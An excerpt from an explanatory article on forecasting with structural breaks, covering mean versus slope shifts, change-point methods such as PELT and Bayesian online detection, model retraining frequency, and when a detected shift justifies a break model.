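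This matters when the errors add up. If the series is monthly growth, the error in the level after a year is the sum of 12 monthly errors. With independent months, the expected square of that sum is 12 if nothing changed, 24 after the slope change and $12^2 + 12 = 156$ after the mean shift.

Slopes can also shift the mean indirectly. If $x$ averages 10 instead of zero, a rise of 0.1 in its slope raises the average of $y$ by 1. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, study such induced shifts in models that forecast a series from its own past. In the model

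$$y_t = c + r\,y_{t-1} + \text{noise},$$

the long-run mean is $c/(1-r)$. With $c = 5$ and $r = 0.5$, it is 10. If $c$ falls to 2 and $r$ rises to 0.8, both parameters have changed a lot but the mean is still 10, and the forecasts have no systematic error. If only $r$ rises to 0.8, the mean becomes 25. Forecasts made from a starting value of 10 are then too low by 3 on average at one period ahead and by about 14 at twelve.

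Clements and Hendry show the same contrast in a simulation of two series that depend on each other's past values. When they changed every intercept and feedback parameter by 30 to 100 standard deviations of the noise but kept the means fixed, the plotted series looked almost the same. A shift of only three standard deviations in the means was obvious, even when it lasted a single period.

Hendry and Mizon, in *Reformulating Empirical Macro-econometric Modelling*, conclude that changes in the coefficients of zero-mean variables are hard to detect and unlikely to explain forecast failure. The difficulty depends on the test. A regression of the errors on $x$ would detect the slope change in the first example about as easily as the average error reveals the mean shift. But the analyst has to suspect $x$ to run that regression, whereas anyone can notice the run of same-sign errors that a mean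 shift produces.

### A case from British banking

Both ideas apply to a well-known failure in forecasting M1, a narrow measure of the British money supply that includes current accounts. After a 1984 change in the law, banks began to pay interest on these accounts. Within about six quarters, the rate rose from zero to near the competitive rate of about 12%, and depositors moved large sums into the accounts. Existing models measured the cost of holding M1 by the interest available elsewhere, so they did not account for the interest that current accounts now paid.

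Clements and Hendry fitted such a model to data up to mid-1985 and forecast the next four years. The model's equation for M1 had been stable for almost a decade. The one-quarter-ahead forecasts showed real M1 falling during its fastest rise on record, and almost all the outcomes were outside the 95% forecast intervals.

Hendry and Mizon report that models which subtracted the new interest on M1 from the competitive rate kept forecasting well once the change was observed. The models' estimated parameters were also the same after the break as before. The cost of holding money had changed, but people still responded to that cost in the same way.

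This is good evidence that forecasts can fail while the relation of interest stays constant. It also shows that whether the parameters changed depends on the model. In the model without the new interest rate, the average level of money people wanted to hold had shifted, and a test of that model's constant could well have found a break.

### The four combinations

An analyst can't observe the true parameters, so "stable" in the table below means only that tests found no clear change.

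| Parameters | Accuracy | What this suggests | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | The model still works under recent conditions, or there are too few data to reveal a change. | How large a change the tests could have missed, and whether the test dates cover the conditions expected next. |
| Stable | Changed | The noise or the inputs vary more or less than before, or a variable outside the model has changed. | The error of a simple benchmark, the variance of the inputs, the average error, and recent data that may still be revised. |
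| Changed | Stable | The change is small, something has offset it, or the input concerned has hardly moved. | The recent variance of that input, and accuracy at other horizons. |
| Changed | Changed | The parameter change may have caused the change in accuracy, or the original relation was a fluke. | Whether the dates match, whether refitting restores accuracy, whether the mean shifted, and whether the relation holds in older data. |

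A parameter change can matter even if it hasn't noticeably affected accuracy yet. Suppose the true slope has risen from 1 to 2, the model still uses 1, and the variance of $x$ has fallen to 0.01. The expected squared error is then 1.01, barely above the 1 that the correct slope would give. If the variance of $x$ returns to 4, the error rises to 5. Even before then, the old slope can lead to bad decisions if someone uses it for more than forecasting. For example, a shop that spends the same on advertising every month may forecast its sales well with the wrong slope, but choose the wrong budget for next year.

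## How do change-point models work?

Change-point models estimate changes as part of producing a forecast, whereas a test for a change only indicates whether one occurred and perhaps when. Some models divide the past into segments and forecast from the last one. Others update the probability of a recent change with each new observation, or allow for future changes.

### Dividing the past into segments

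A segmentation model assumes that the parameters are constant within each segment and change between segments. An extra change never makes the fit to past data worse, so minimising misfit alone would put a change after every observation. The analyst therefore adds a penalty $\beta$ for each of the $m$ changes and minimises

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m+1} C(\text{segment } j) + \beta m,$$

where $C$ is the misfit within a segment, such as the sum of squared residuals divided by the noise variance.

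Dynamic programming finds the exact minimum without trying every combination of dates. Let $F(s)$ be the lowest possible total for the first $s$ observations. If the last change comes right after observation $t$, the best way to divide the data up to $t$ doesn't depend on anything later. So

$$F(s) = \min_{0 \le t < s}\left[F(t) + C(t+1,\dots,s) + \beta\right],$$

with $F(0) = -\beta$ so that the first segment carries no penalty. Take the observations 0, 1, 5 and 6, with a noise variance of 1 and a penalty of 3:

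| Observations so far | No change | Last change after 1st | After 2nd | After 3rd | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | | | | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3 | | | 0.5 |
| 3 | 14 | 11 | 3.5 | | 3.5 |
| 4 | 26 | 17 | 4 | 6.5 | 4 |

The best solution has one change, after the second observation. Each row uses the lowest totals from the rows above, so the computation grows with the square of the length of the series. Bai and Perron's algorithm uses the same principle but finds the best dates separately for each number of changes.

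For very long series, Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, developed a faster method called PELT (pruned exact linear time). It permanently drops a candidate date $t$ as soon as

$$F(t) + C(t+1,\dots,s) \ge F(s).$$

From then on, a last change at $s$ is always at least as good as one at $t$. In the example, the third row rules out "no change" and "after the first", so the fourth row needs two calculations instead of four. PELT still gives the exact answer. Its running time grows in proportion to the length of the series if changes keep occurring, but if they are rare, PELT can rule out few candidates and may be no faster than the full calculation.

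Binary segmentation is an older shortcut that finds the best single split, then looks for further splits within each part. It is usually even faster than PELT, but it can miss the best set of splits, and Killick and colleagues found PELT substantially more accurate.

### What the penalty does

A common choice of penalty comes from the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). For a regression with $n$ observations, $k$ estimated parameters and normally distributed noise, it is

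$$\text{BIC} = n\ln\left(\frac{SSR}{n}\right) + k\ln n,$$

where $SSR$ is the sum of squared residuals. The analyst chooses the model with the lowest value.

In the shop example, splitting the 60 months of data lowered the sum of squared residuals from 120 to 100, which reduces the first term of BIC by $60\ln(1.2) = 10.9$. The split adds two coefficients and a date, which raises the second term by $3\ln 60 = 12.3$, so BIC favours the single regression. If the analyst had chosen the date in advance, only the two coefficients would count, the penalty would be 8.2, and BIC would favour the split. Akaike's criterion (AIC), which adds 2 per parameter, favours the split even if the date counts as a parameter. The evidence is borderline, as it was in the sup-Wald test, so the choice of model depends on the penalty.

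A date found by searching needs a larger penalty than an ordinary coefficient because the search picks the most favourable of many splits. If the noise variance is 1, adding one useless coefficient at a fixed date lowers the sum of squares by 1 on average. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz (2024), in *The Multiple Change-in-Gaussian-Mean Problem*, cite a proof about all stretches of consecutive observations in a series of pure noise. If the square of each stretch's sum is divided by the stretch's length, the largest result is unlikely to be much above $2\ln n$, where $n$ is the number of observations in the series. This threshold is 8.2 for 60 observations and 13.8 for 1,000.

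For a shift in the mean, BIC's penalty is $2\ln n$, with $\ln n$ for the new mean and $\ln n$ for the date. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz point out that this is practically the smallest penalty for which the usual proof shows that the estimated number of changes is right in large samples. AIC's penalty is only 4, however long the series is. In a long series with no change, a search over the middle 70% of dates would find an improvement in fit of more than 4 about 40% of the time.

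Zhang and Siegmund's modified BIC, from 2007, charges explicitly more for the date. *tidychangepoint* (2024), a software guide, gives its penalty for $m$ changes in the mean as

$$3m\ln n + \sum_{j=1}^{m+1}\ln\frac{\ell_j}{n},$$

where $\ell_j$ is the length of segment $j$. Rearranging the terms shows that each date costs $2\ln n$, while each mean costs only $\ln \ell_j$, the logarithm of the number of observations used to estimate it. For a change halfway through 60 months, the total is 10.9 instead of BIC's 8.2.

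An analyst may also know that some dates, such as the month of a tax change, are more plausible change points than others. *Pi-Change* (2026) is a version of PELT that raises the penalty at dates without such support and doesn't lower it at any date. This helps only if the information comes from outside the series.

### A jump in level or a bend in slope

A segmentation model also has to specify what can change. With a jump, the series moves to a new level at date $\tau$. With a bend, the trend line stays connected but gets steeper or flatter:

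$$y_t = a + bt + c\max(0,\,t-\tau) + \text{noise}.$$

A jump in level shifts every later forecast by the same amount, while the effect of a bend, or change in slope, grows with the forecast horizon. In *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection*, Grantham, Clarke and Shi (2026) find a bend in global temperatures in 1974, when warming rose from 0.0037 to 0.02 °C a year. Twenty years later, the old and new trend lines are 0.33 °C apart. A model that allowed only jumps would have to approximate the steeper slope with a series of false upward jumps, and would then forecast no further warming.

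Jumps and bends also need different penalties. Nakajima and Ninomiya (2025), in *Akaike information criterion for segmented regression models*, show that AIC should add a penalty of 6 for the date of a jump, but 2 for the date of a bend, the same as for an ordinary parameter. Moving the date of a jump by one month assigns an observation to a different level, so the fit changes abruptly and the search has many chances to fit noise. Moving a bend slightly hardly changes the line near it, so its date behaves like an ordinary coefficient. Their result assumes that the bend is real. If the true line is straight, a search for the best bend still fits noise, and a penalty of 2 can be too low.

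Using British data on new COVID-19 infections, Nakajima and Ninomiya found that some of the jumps in an earlier analysis may not exist, because a connected line fits well enough. A connected line also makes sense because infections don't usually jump overnight.

A segmentation model forecasts by extending the last segment. If that segment has a constant mean and contains $m$ observations with noise variance $s^2$, the expected squared error is $s^2(1+1/m)$. This error is $1.33s^2$ three observations after a break and soon falls towards $s^2$.

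A new slope takes much longer to estimate accurately. When a straight line is fitted to ten observations, the expected squared error twelve periods ahead is $4.4s^2$, compared with $1.2s^2$ after 40 observations. If the line must start from a known point at the bend, the error after ten observations falls to about $2.3s^2$. All of these values are too low because they assume that the break date is known and that there are no further breaks.

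A change may also be gradual. *Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models for Compositional Time Series with Structural Break Intervention* (2026) tested forecasts during such a transition, using data from four world regions on shares that add up to one. A model with a gradual transition and one with a simpler term for the break had almost the same average error (0.921 and 0.932), while a model without a break had an error of 1.209. But the simpler model's forecast intervals contained only 66% of outcomes, well below their target, and those of the model without a break contained 54%. Allowing for uncertainty about the path of the transition gave better forecast distributions but hardly improved the central forecast.

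### Slow fluctuations that look like breaks

The usual penalties assume independent noise. In the temperature data, however, Grantham and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.53 between neighbouring years' deviations from the trend. Once the model accounts for this, the further acceleration that some analyses find since 1974 is not significant and would have to be at least 55% larger to be detectable. Their method fits trends, seasonal patterns and autocorrelation together with the changes, which lets them compare these explanations using BIC.

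A larger BIC penalty doesn't solve the problem if the series has *long memory*, meaning that correlations fade so slowly that even averages over long stretches keep wandering. *Physics-Informed Fractional Load Forecasting With Memory-Aware Break Detection for Reserve Scheduling* (2026), a paper on electricity demand, proves that BIC then almost certainly finds false breaks in a long enough series. Splitting a series after a share $\lambda$ of its $n$ observations reduces the sum of squares by

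$$n\lambda(1-\lambda)(\bar{y}_1-\bar{y}_2)^2,$$

where $\bar{y}_1$ and $\bar{y}_2$ are the averages before and after the split. With independent noise, the difference between the averages shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, so at any given date this reduction stays about the same size as the series grows. With long memory the difference shrinks more slowly, and the reduction grows like $n^{2d}$, where $d$ is between 0 and 0.5 and measures the strength of the memory. Any power of $n$ eventually exceeds a multiple of $\ln n$, so the false break wins.

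### Updating the probability of a change

Segmentation produces one set of change dates, so a small difference in the data can switch the forecast from the old level to the new one. The method in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) instead keeps a probability for every possible *run length*, the time since the last change.

Suppose a shop's sales have long varied around a known level with a standard deviation of 1, and the chance of a change before any given month is 1 in 100. Sales are then about 2.7 above the old level for two months in a row. The probability density of the first odd observation, which measures how well a regime predicted it, is 0.01 under the old regime. Under a new regime the density is 0.1, because the new level could be almost anywhere and the forecast is spread thinly. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a change occurred just before this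 month is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.1}{0.01 \times 0.1 + 0.99 \times 0.01} = 0.09.$$

If there was a change, the first month has already given some idea of the new level. The second odd observation therefore has a higher density under the new regime, 0.3, while its density under the old one is again 0.01. If no further change is possible, the probability becomes

$$\frac{0.092 \times 0.3}{0.092 \times 0.3 + 0.908 \times 0.01} = 0.75.$$

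If sales had returned to the old level in the second month, the probability would have fallen to about 1.5%. This is how the method distinguishes a break from an outlier.

The full algorithm also allows for a change between the two odd months. The probability is then 24% that the old regime continues, 73% that a new one began before the first odd month and 3% that one began before the second. With a constant probability of change $H$, each update has four steps:

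1. For each possible run length, calculate the density of the new observation using only the data from that run.
2. Multiply this density by the run length's current probability.
3. Divide the results by their sum, so that they add up to one.
4. Multiply each by $1-H$ and make that run one period longer. Give the remaining probability, $H$, to a run length of zero, which means that the next observation will start a new regime.

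The forecast is an average of the predictions for each run length, weighted by the run lengths' probabilities. In the simplified example with a 75% chance of a change, the prediction for the next month is 0 under the old regime and about 2.6 under the new one, so the average is 1.9. The forecast's standard deviation rises from 1 to about 1.6, mostly because it is unclear which regime applies. If sales stay near the new level, the probability of a change approaches one and the standard deviation falls back towards 1. Until then, the average alone can be misleading, because the outcome is more likely to be near 2.6 than near 1.9.

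Adams and MacKay saw the same rise in uncertainty in 4,050 measurements taken while drilling a well, whose level shifts between layers of rock. They assumed an average of 250 measurements between changes. The assumed frequency of change can matter a lot when data are scarce. If the prior probability of a change were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100, the two odd months would raise it to only 23%.

The number of possible run lengths grows with every observation, so Adams and MacKay suggest dropping those with negligible probability. *Bagel* (2026) speeds up the calculation for linear models by merging the distributions for different run lengths.

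### Allowing for breaks that have not happened yet

Adams and MacKay's method forecasts the next observation, and the chance of another change by then is usually small. The chance grows with the forecast horizon. If the probability of a change is 1% a month, the probability of at least one change is 11% within a year and 45% within five years. A model that includes only past breaks sets these probabilities to zero.

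The table shows how much this matters for a series whose noise has a standard deviation of 1. The current level is known and equals the average level across all regimes. After a break, the new level is drawn from a normal distribution centered on that average, with a standard deviation of 3.

| Horizon | Standard deviation if no new break is possible | Standard deviation with new breaks | Outcomes inside the first model's 95% interval |
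|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.00 | 1.04 | 95% |
| 12 months | 1.00 | 1.42 | 89% |
| 60 months | 1.00 | 2.25 | 73% |

The model without new breaks is therefore about right one month ahead but badly overconfident five years ahead. Its central forecast can also be wrong. If the current level is 3 above the average, the best forecast for five years ahead is only 1.6 above the average, because there is a 45% chance that the level will have changed by then.

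To make such forecasts, the analyst needs to know how large future breaks are likely to be. Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2006), in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, estimate this from past breaks. They assume that the parameters of every regime come from one common distribution, and simulate the future many times:

1. Draw the parameters of the current regime, the common distribution and the probability of a break from the values that the data support.
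2. For each future period, draw whether a break occurs.
3. If one does, draw new parameters from the common distribution. Otherwise, keep the current ones.
4. Simulate the series up to the horizon.

The simulated outcomes form the forecast distribution. Just after a break, the current regime has few observations, so its parameters are uncertain and the forecast relies more on the common distribution. At long horizons, the possibility of new breaks widens the forecast distribution further. The calculation can also average over different numbers of past breaks, giving more weight to the numbers that the data support better.

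The 2004 working-paper version applied the method to the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills. Data from 1947 to 1997 supported six breaks. The method's forecasts for the next 60 months had a root mean squared error of 1.36 percentage points, compared with 2.06 for a model fitted on all the data and 2.00 for one fitted on the last five years. About two thirds of outcomes in 2001 and 2002 fell in the extreme 10% of the forecast distribution when the model assumed no new breaks, and none did when it allowed them.

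This is weaker evidence than 60 forecasts would usually provide, because they all start from December 1997 and so cover a single path of interest rates, which happened to include a sharp fall after 2000. The common distribution also has to be estimated from just seven regimes, and it can't account for a kind of break that has never occurred.

### Regimes that return

Hamilton's Markov-switching model, from the late 1980s, has a small number of regimes that can recur, with fixed probabilities of moving between them. If the economy alternates between expansions and recessions, a forecaster can treat each recession as a return to an earlier regime.

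Suppose growth averages 3% in expansions and −2% in recessions. The chance that an expansion continues into the next quarter is 95%, and for a recession it is 75%. If the economy is certainly in recession now, the growth forecast for next quarter is

$$0.75 \times (-2) + 0.25 \times 3 = -0.75\%.$$

Repeating the calculation gives 1.2% for four quarters ahead and 2.1% for twelve, the latter close to the long-run average of 2.2%. In practice the current regime is uncertain, so the model first estimates the probability of each regime with Bayes' rule, much as in the sales example.

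Just after a switch, the forecast is uncertain mainly because the data don't yet show clearly which regime applies. Once they do, the model can use estimates from earlier recessions instead of estimating everything from a few new observations. At long horizons, the forecast distribution approaches a mixture of the known regimes.

Pesaran and his co-authors treat Markov switching as the special case of their model in which new parameters can take only a few values. They note that this restriction makes estimation more efficient if regimes recur, but otherwise gives estimates that stay wrong however much data are added.

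### Gradual drift

If customers' habits change a little every month, there may be no single break whose date can be estimated. A *time-varying-parameter model* instead lets a coefficient take a small random step each period. For a drifting mean, this amounts to simple exponential smoothing. The forecast uses the latest estimate, and its uncertainty grows with the horizon because the coefficient has more time to drift. With a smoothing parameter of 0.3 and noise of standard deviation 1, the forecast error has a standard deviation of 1.2 one month ahead, 1.7 at 12 months and 3.0 at 60.

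This model allows for future change, but it handles a sudden break badly. If the mean jumps by 5, the expected errors in the following forecasts are 5, 3.5, 2.5 and so on. The model's stated standard deviation remains at 1.2 because it depends on the assumed size of the steps, not on the latest errors. To respond to the break, the model would need steps whose typical size can change, or a separate probability of a large jump.

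*Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) compares methods that reset the parameters at a change, methods that let them drift, and hybrids of the two. Forecasters face the same choice when they combine several models with weights that vary over time. Rossi describes methods in which the weights drift, switch between regimes, or move smoothly with occasional rapid changes.

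How quickly a method recovers from a jump depends on how it uses past data. *SynForecast* (2026) generated panels of 300 monthly series, each with 144 observations, and compared forecasts of the last 18 observations with and without an earlier jump in level. The jump was three times the series' median standard deviation. AutoETS, which chooses automatically among exponential smoothing models, lost only a little accuracy if the jump came at least six months before the forecast. NHITS, a neural network that uses only the 18 months before the forecast, did much worse if the jump fell within those months but was almost unaffected by older jumps. A forecast that repeats the values from a year earlier was affected only by jumps in the year before the forecast.

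## When does a detected shift justify a change-point model?

A detected shift justifies a change-point model if it has lasted, is large enough to affect decisions, and is followed by enough data to estimate the new conditions. It should also remain significant after allowing for the search that found it, and not come from a data error or a changed definition. The change-point model also has to forecast later dates better than simpler remedies, such as refitting the old model or shortening the training window, and for many real shifts it does not.

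Suppose a shop's monthly sales forecasts used to have independent errors that averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 10 units. In the last six months, sales exceeded the forecasts by 22, 15, 31, 18, 9 and 25 units. The average is 20, or two standard deviations.

### Has anything really changed?

A single outlier can produce a high average, so it helps to recalculate the average without the largest error. Without the 31, the shop's five remaining errors still average 17.8. If the errors had been 120 and five zeros, the average would also have been 20, but it would have dropped to zero without the largest error.

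A shop's sales may stay high for six months and still fall back in the seventh. How long a shift must last to justify a change-point model depends on the forecast horizon. If a competitor has closed for eight months of renovation, the shop should raise its forecasts for next month but not for next year. The sales data can't show that the competitor will reopen, but someone at the shop may know.

The shop should also check whether sales changed or only the way it counts them. Rossi lists seasonal adjustment, new sources and changed definitions among the reasons why GDP figures are revised. If the shop's software began to include online orders six months ago, the best remedy is to add online orders to the older figures. If nobody can reconstruct the older online orders, a break in the model is a good solution, and its exact date is in the software records.

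The evidence also has to survive a correction for the search. The z-score of a shift is its size divided by its standard error. With a known old mean, a shift of $d$, noise of standard deviation $s$ and $n$ observations since the shift, it is

$$z = \frac{d\sqrt{n}}{s}.$$

For the shop, this is $20\sqrt{6}/10 = 4.9$, far above the usual threshold of 1.96. But a shop that checks 200 products every month makes 2,400 checks a year. Dividing the 5% level equally among those checks raises the threshold to about 4.3, which is still below 4.9. This correction is somewhat too strict because successive checks share most of their data.

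### How large a shift, after how many months?

A shift of half a standard deviation gives a z-score of only 1.2 after six months. The z-score would take 16 months to reach 1.96 and about six years to reach 4.3, whereas a shift of two standard deviations reaches 4.3 in five months. These z-scores are slightly too high if the old mean is an estimate. With 60 months of earlier data, the shop's z-score falls from 4.9 to 4.7.

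A real shift is not always worth modelling. The table compares five ways to forecast the next month when a shift may have occurred six months ago, on a date the analyst knows. The values are expected squared errors, scaled so that the noise variance is 1.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Keep old mean | Use mean of last six | Use it only if significant at 5% | Average old and new means | Old mean plus latest error |
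|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.17 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.17 | 1.27 | 1.10 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.17 | 1.40 | 1.29 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 5.00 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 2.04 | 2.00 |

Keeping the old mean adds $d^2$ to the squared error, while estimating a new one adds $1/n$. The new mean is therefore better if the expected z-score is above 1, which is a much lower threshold than statistical significance requires.

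After a shift of half a standard deviation, testing before switching gives worse forecasts than never switching. The test detects such a shift only about 23% of the time. When it does, the six values are usually higher than expected by chance, so the estimated shift averages about twice the true one. The test nearly always detects a shift of two standard deviations, and forecasts after such a shift are as good as those that use the new mean from the start.

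Whether a shift is large enough to matter also depends on the decision. For the shop, a shift of half a standard deviation is 5 units a month. If the supplier delivers in cases of 50, correcting the forecast will change few monthly orders. Over a year, though, the shift adds up to 60 units, while the standard deviation of the yearly noise is about 35, so the shift matters for an annual contract.

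### What simpler remedies can do

Refitting the same model on all the data is the easiest remedy, but it adapts slowly. If the shop has 60 months of old data and six of new data, refitting the mean on all 66 months moves it only 9% of the way to the new level. Using only the last 12 months moves it halfway.

A short window can also make forecasts look too certain. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (Pesaran and Smith, 2024) points out that estimates from calm years understate uncertainty, as happened before the financial crisis. The paper adds that the Bank of England estimated its models on 30 years of low inflation and so discounted the evidence from the 1970s and 1980s. An analyst can avoid some of this overconfidence by estimating the mean from recent data and the size of the noise from a longer period.

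*Intercept correction*, which Rossi attributes to Clements and Hendry, leaves the model alone and adds its latest error to the next forecast:

$$\hat{y}^{\,c}_{t+h|t} = \hat{y}_{t+h|t} + e_t.$$

Here $e_t$ is the error of the forecast for date $t$ that was made $h$ periods earlier. The shop's last error was 25, so it would add 25 units to next month's forecast. This removes the bias from a lasting shift after one observation, but it also adds the noise in that observation, which doubles the error variance. The correction therefore helps only if the shift is larger than one standard deviation of the noise. It can also make the forecast worse after an outlier. If a one-off bulk order had caused an error of 120, the next forecast would be 120 units too high.

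Adding only part of the latest error to the forecast is often safer than adding all of it. After a shift of one standard deviation, the expected squared error is 2 with either no correction or a full one, but 1.5 with half. The analyst can also add the average of several recent errors. If the shop adds the average of all six, it gets the same forecast as a change-point model that puts the break six months ago. For a simple shift in the mean, the main advantages of a change-point model are that it estimates the date of the shift and can account for uncertainty about that date.

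Forecast averaging works best when the shift is small or doubtful. In the table, the average of the old and new means has the lowest error after a shift of half a standard deviation, and adds little error if nothing changed. After a large shift, it removes only half of the bias. Pesaran and Smith suggest averaging forecasts that use different rates of exponential weighting, for example with each observation getting between 96% and 99% of the weight of the next one. The weight halves about every 17 periods at 96% and every 69 periods at 99%.

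### How often should a model be refitted?

When refitting takes little computation, one option is to refit whenever new data arrive. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested this on two large retail datasets, one of 28,298 daily series from Walmart and one of 15,053 weekly series, mostly from American online sellers. Zanotti trained ten global models on the weekly data, and eight of them also on the daily data, under schedules that ranged from retraining every week to training once for a whole test year.

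For most models, the error of the central forecasts rose by less than 5% even without any retraining during the year. On the weekly data, some of the less frequent retraining schedules were significantly more accurate than retraining every week. Forecasts of the whole range of outcomes lost somewhat more accuracy on the daily data, up to 5 or 6%.

Retraining every month instead of every week often cut computing time by about 75%, but the savings depended on the type of model. On the daily data, the reduction was almost 75% for models such as decision trees but could be less than 30% for neural networks. For a retailer of roughly Walmart's size, Zanotti estimates that daily forecasts would cost about $750,000 with weekly retraining and $250,000 with none.

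Zanotti also found the best schedule for each series. For central forecasts, it was typically every three to four weeks on the daily data and every eight to ten weeks on the weekly data. For the range of outcomes, it was about every two weeks on the daily data and four on the weekly data. Each schedule was chosen as the best of ten on the test data, so its advantage is probably smaller on new data.

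The results are good evidence against frequent retraining when demand is stable, but Zanotti assumed stability and did not test what happens after a break. The training window also expanded over time, so each weekly retraining added only seven days to data that began in 2011, which would hardly have helped the models adapt to a sudden shift. Zanotti suggests retraining when errors exceed a threshold, but leaves that for future work.

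Models fitted to one series at a time may need refitting more often than global models. In a follow-up, *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, exponential smoothing on the Walmart data became steadily less accurate the less often it was refitted. A global model learns from thousands of series, so a few more weeks of data change it less.

### Comparing break models without hindsight

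Analysts usually find a break by looking at the whole series. If they then give the break date to a model in a rolling evaluation, its early forecasts use information that no forecaster had at the time, even if the model estimates every mean from past data only. Rossi notes that breaks are easier to detect in hindsight than at the end of the sample, where detecting them is most useful.

Suppose the mean rises by two standard deviations and the analyst forecasts one month ahead for the next 12 months. The noise variance is 1 and the old mean is known. The average expected squared errors are:

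| Method | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Old mean throughout | 5.00 |
| Old mean plus latest error | 2.33 |
| Break model that detects the shift after three months | 2.13 |
| Average of the last six months | 2.01 |
| Break model with the date from hindsight | 1.59 |

The break model looks much better than the six-month average when the break date is chosen in hindsight. In real time, it is slightly worse because its first three forecasts still use the old mean.

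The choice of test dates can reverse this result again. In a stable month, the six-month average has an expected squared error of 1.17, compared with 1.00 for the old mean. With at least nine stable months before the shift and no false alarms, the real-time break model has the lower total error. The test should therefore include stable periods as well as breaks.

For a fair comparison, the analyst tests for a break, estimates its date, fits the model and makes the forecast again at every origin, using only the data available then. The analyst also has to fix the significance level, the penalty for extra breaks and the minimum segment length in advance, because tuning them to find the known break would reintroduce hindsight. The estimated date will move from one origin to the next and some detected breaks will later disappear, and these errors count as part of the method's performance.

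### Do explicit breaks improve forecasts in practice?

Giacomini and Rossi (2014), in *Forecasting in Nonstationary Environments*, conclude that models estimated with a detected break do not forecast well in practice, because the estimated break date may be wrong and the new parameters come from few observations. The same reasons favour keeping some older data in the training window. Rossi reports that Clark and McCracken reached a similar view in 2008.

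Pesaran and Smith are more optimistic about dating a break, but stress that the size of a recent break is hard to estimate. They write that there seems to be no fully satisfactory way to choose the window or the weights.

Models with gradual change have done better in some tests. Giacomini and Rossi cite D'Agostino and colleagues (2013), whose model of inflation, unemployment and interest rates has drifting coefficients and volatility. It gave more accurate forecasts than versions with constant coefficients refitted on either all past data or a moving window.

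In Rossi's review of economic forecasting, the methods that are consistently among the best include averaging many forecasts and Bayesian shrinkage, which pulls uncertain estimates towards values chosen in advance. These comparisons cover many variables and dates, and most of the dates probably don't follow a large break. They are a good reason to use averaging by default, but a model with an explicit break could still help after a large and obvious shift. A break model did better in the Treasury bill forecasts described earlier, but those covered only one path of interest rates.

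Sometimes the best response to a detected shift is to add a missing variable. Rossi cites an inflation study by Groen, Paap and Ravazzolo (2013) in which models that allowed for breaks needed far fewer predictors. This may mean that some apparent breaks arise because a small model omits an important variable.

### When waiting costs more than a false alarm

A forecaster who waits for conclusive evidence of a shift may use a poor model for years. Chiu, Hayes and colleagues (2019), in *A New Approach for Detecting Shifts in Forecast Accuracy*, argue that the usual 5% significance level gives too little weight to this risk. They note that almost ten years after the Great Recession began, each quarterly series had only about 30 forecast errors from after the recession. Neighbouring errors are also correlated, so they provide even less information than their number suggests.

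They therefore choose the significance level that minimises the expected loss from both kinds of mistake:

1. Assign a cost to each mistake. They assume that changing a good model and keeping a bad one cost the same, and that a correct decision costs nothing.
2. Use the errors from a base period to estimate how they depend on past errors and how much their average has shifted before.
3. Simulate many samples of the same length, some without a shift and some with shifts of different sizes.
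4. For each size, find the significance level with the lowest expected loss. Average these levels, giving more weight to the more likely sizes.

The reasoning is easiest to follow if the size of the possible shift is known. Let $z$ be the z-score that it would produce on average, $p$ its probability, $F$ the cost of a false alarm and $M$ the cost of missing the shift. The expected loss is lowest if the forecaster acts when the observed z-score exceeds

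$$\frac{z}{2} + \frac{1}{z}\ln\frac{(1-p)F}{pM}.$$

If both mistakes are equally bad and a shift has a 50% chance of having occurred, the threshold is $z/2$. For a shift of half a standard deviation after six months, the threshold is 0.6. The forecaster then misses 27% of such shifts and raises a false alarm in 27% of samples without one. With the usual threshold of 1.96, the forecaster would miss 77% of the shifts.

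The result depends heavily on how likely a shift is. If the probability is 10%, the threshold for the same shift rises to 2.4, stricter than the usual one. The formula in Chiu and colleagues gives both error rates equal weight, as if a shift were as likely as not. That may be reasonable after a financial crisis, but much less so for a routine monthly check.

They compared their approach with the 5% rule in simulations. They set the loss from a false alarm at 1 and the loss from missing a shift equal to the shift's size in standard errors, which the forecaster did not know in advance.

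| Size of shift, in standard errors | Average loss, chosen level | Average loss, 5% rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

The chosen level roughly halved the loss for shifts of two or three standard errors. It did worse for larger shifts because either rule would usually detect them and the chosen level produced more false alarms.

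Chiu and colleagues then tested the Bank's forecasts of 13 economic series at four horizons, comparing average errors in 2012 to 2016 with those since late 2000. The chosen significance levels ranged from 28% to 50%. At 50%, the test can hardly distinguish a shift from no shift. Even if nothing had changed, the 52 tests would produce about 22 false signals at these levels, compared with two or three at the 5% level.

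The levels were often much lower in tests of whether a shift in one variable's errors affects the forecasts of another. For inflation a year ahead, the level was 47% in the test on inflation alone and 10% in the test for an effect from a shift in wage forecasts. The forecast errors of related variables move together, which gives the second test more information.

One signal concerned the Bank's estimates of current GDP growth. Their average error was 0.15 percentage points in 2012 to 2016, down from 0.23 in the non-crisis years of the base period. The bias seemed to have risen only because large negative errors in 2008 and 2009 had brought the average for the whole base period down to −0.04.

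Another signal came from forecasts of real government spending. The Bank took the nominal figures from government publications but forecast prices itself. The problem appeared to be in the price forecast, and modelling a break in the spending series would have hidden it.

Chiu and colleagues describe a signal as the first step in a triage, followed by a closer look at each case. That is the right use for it, because we should expect many false alarms. A signal at the 30 or 40% level justifies an investigation or a small, easily reversed correction, but not a permanent break in the model.

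### A decision sequence

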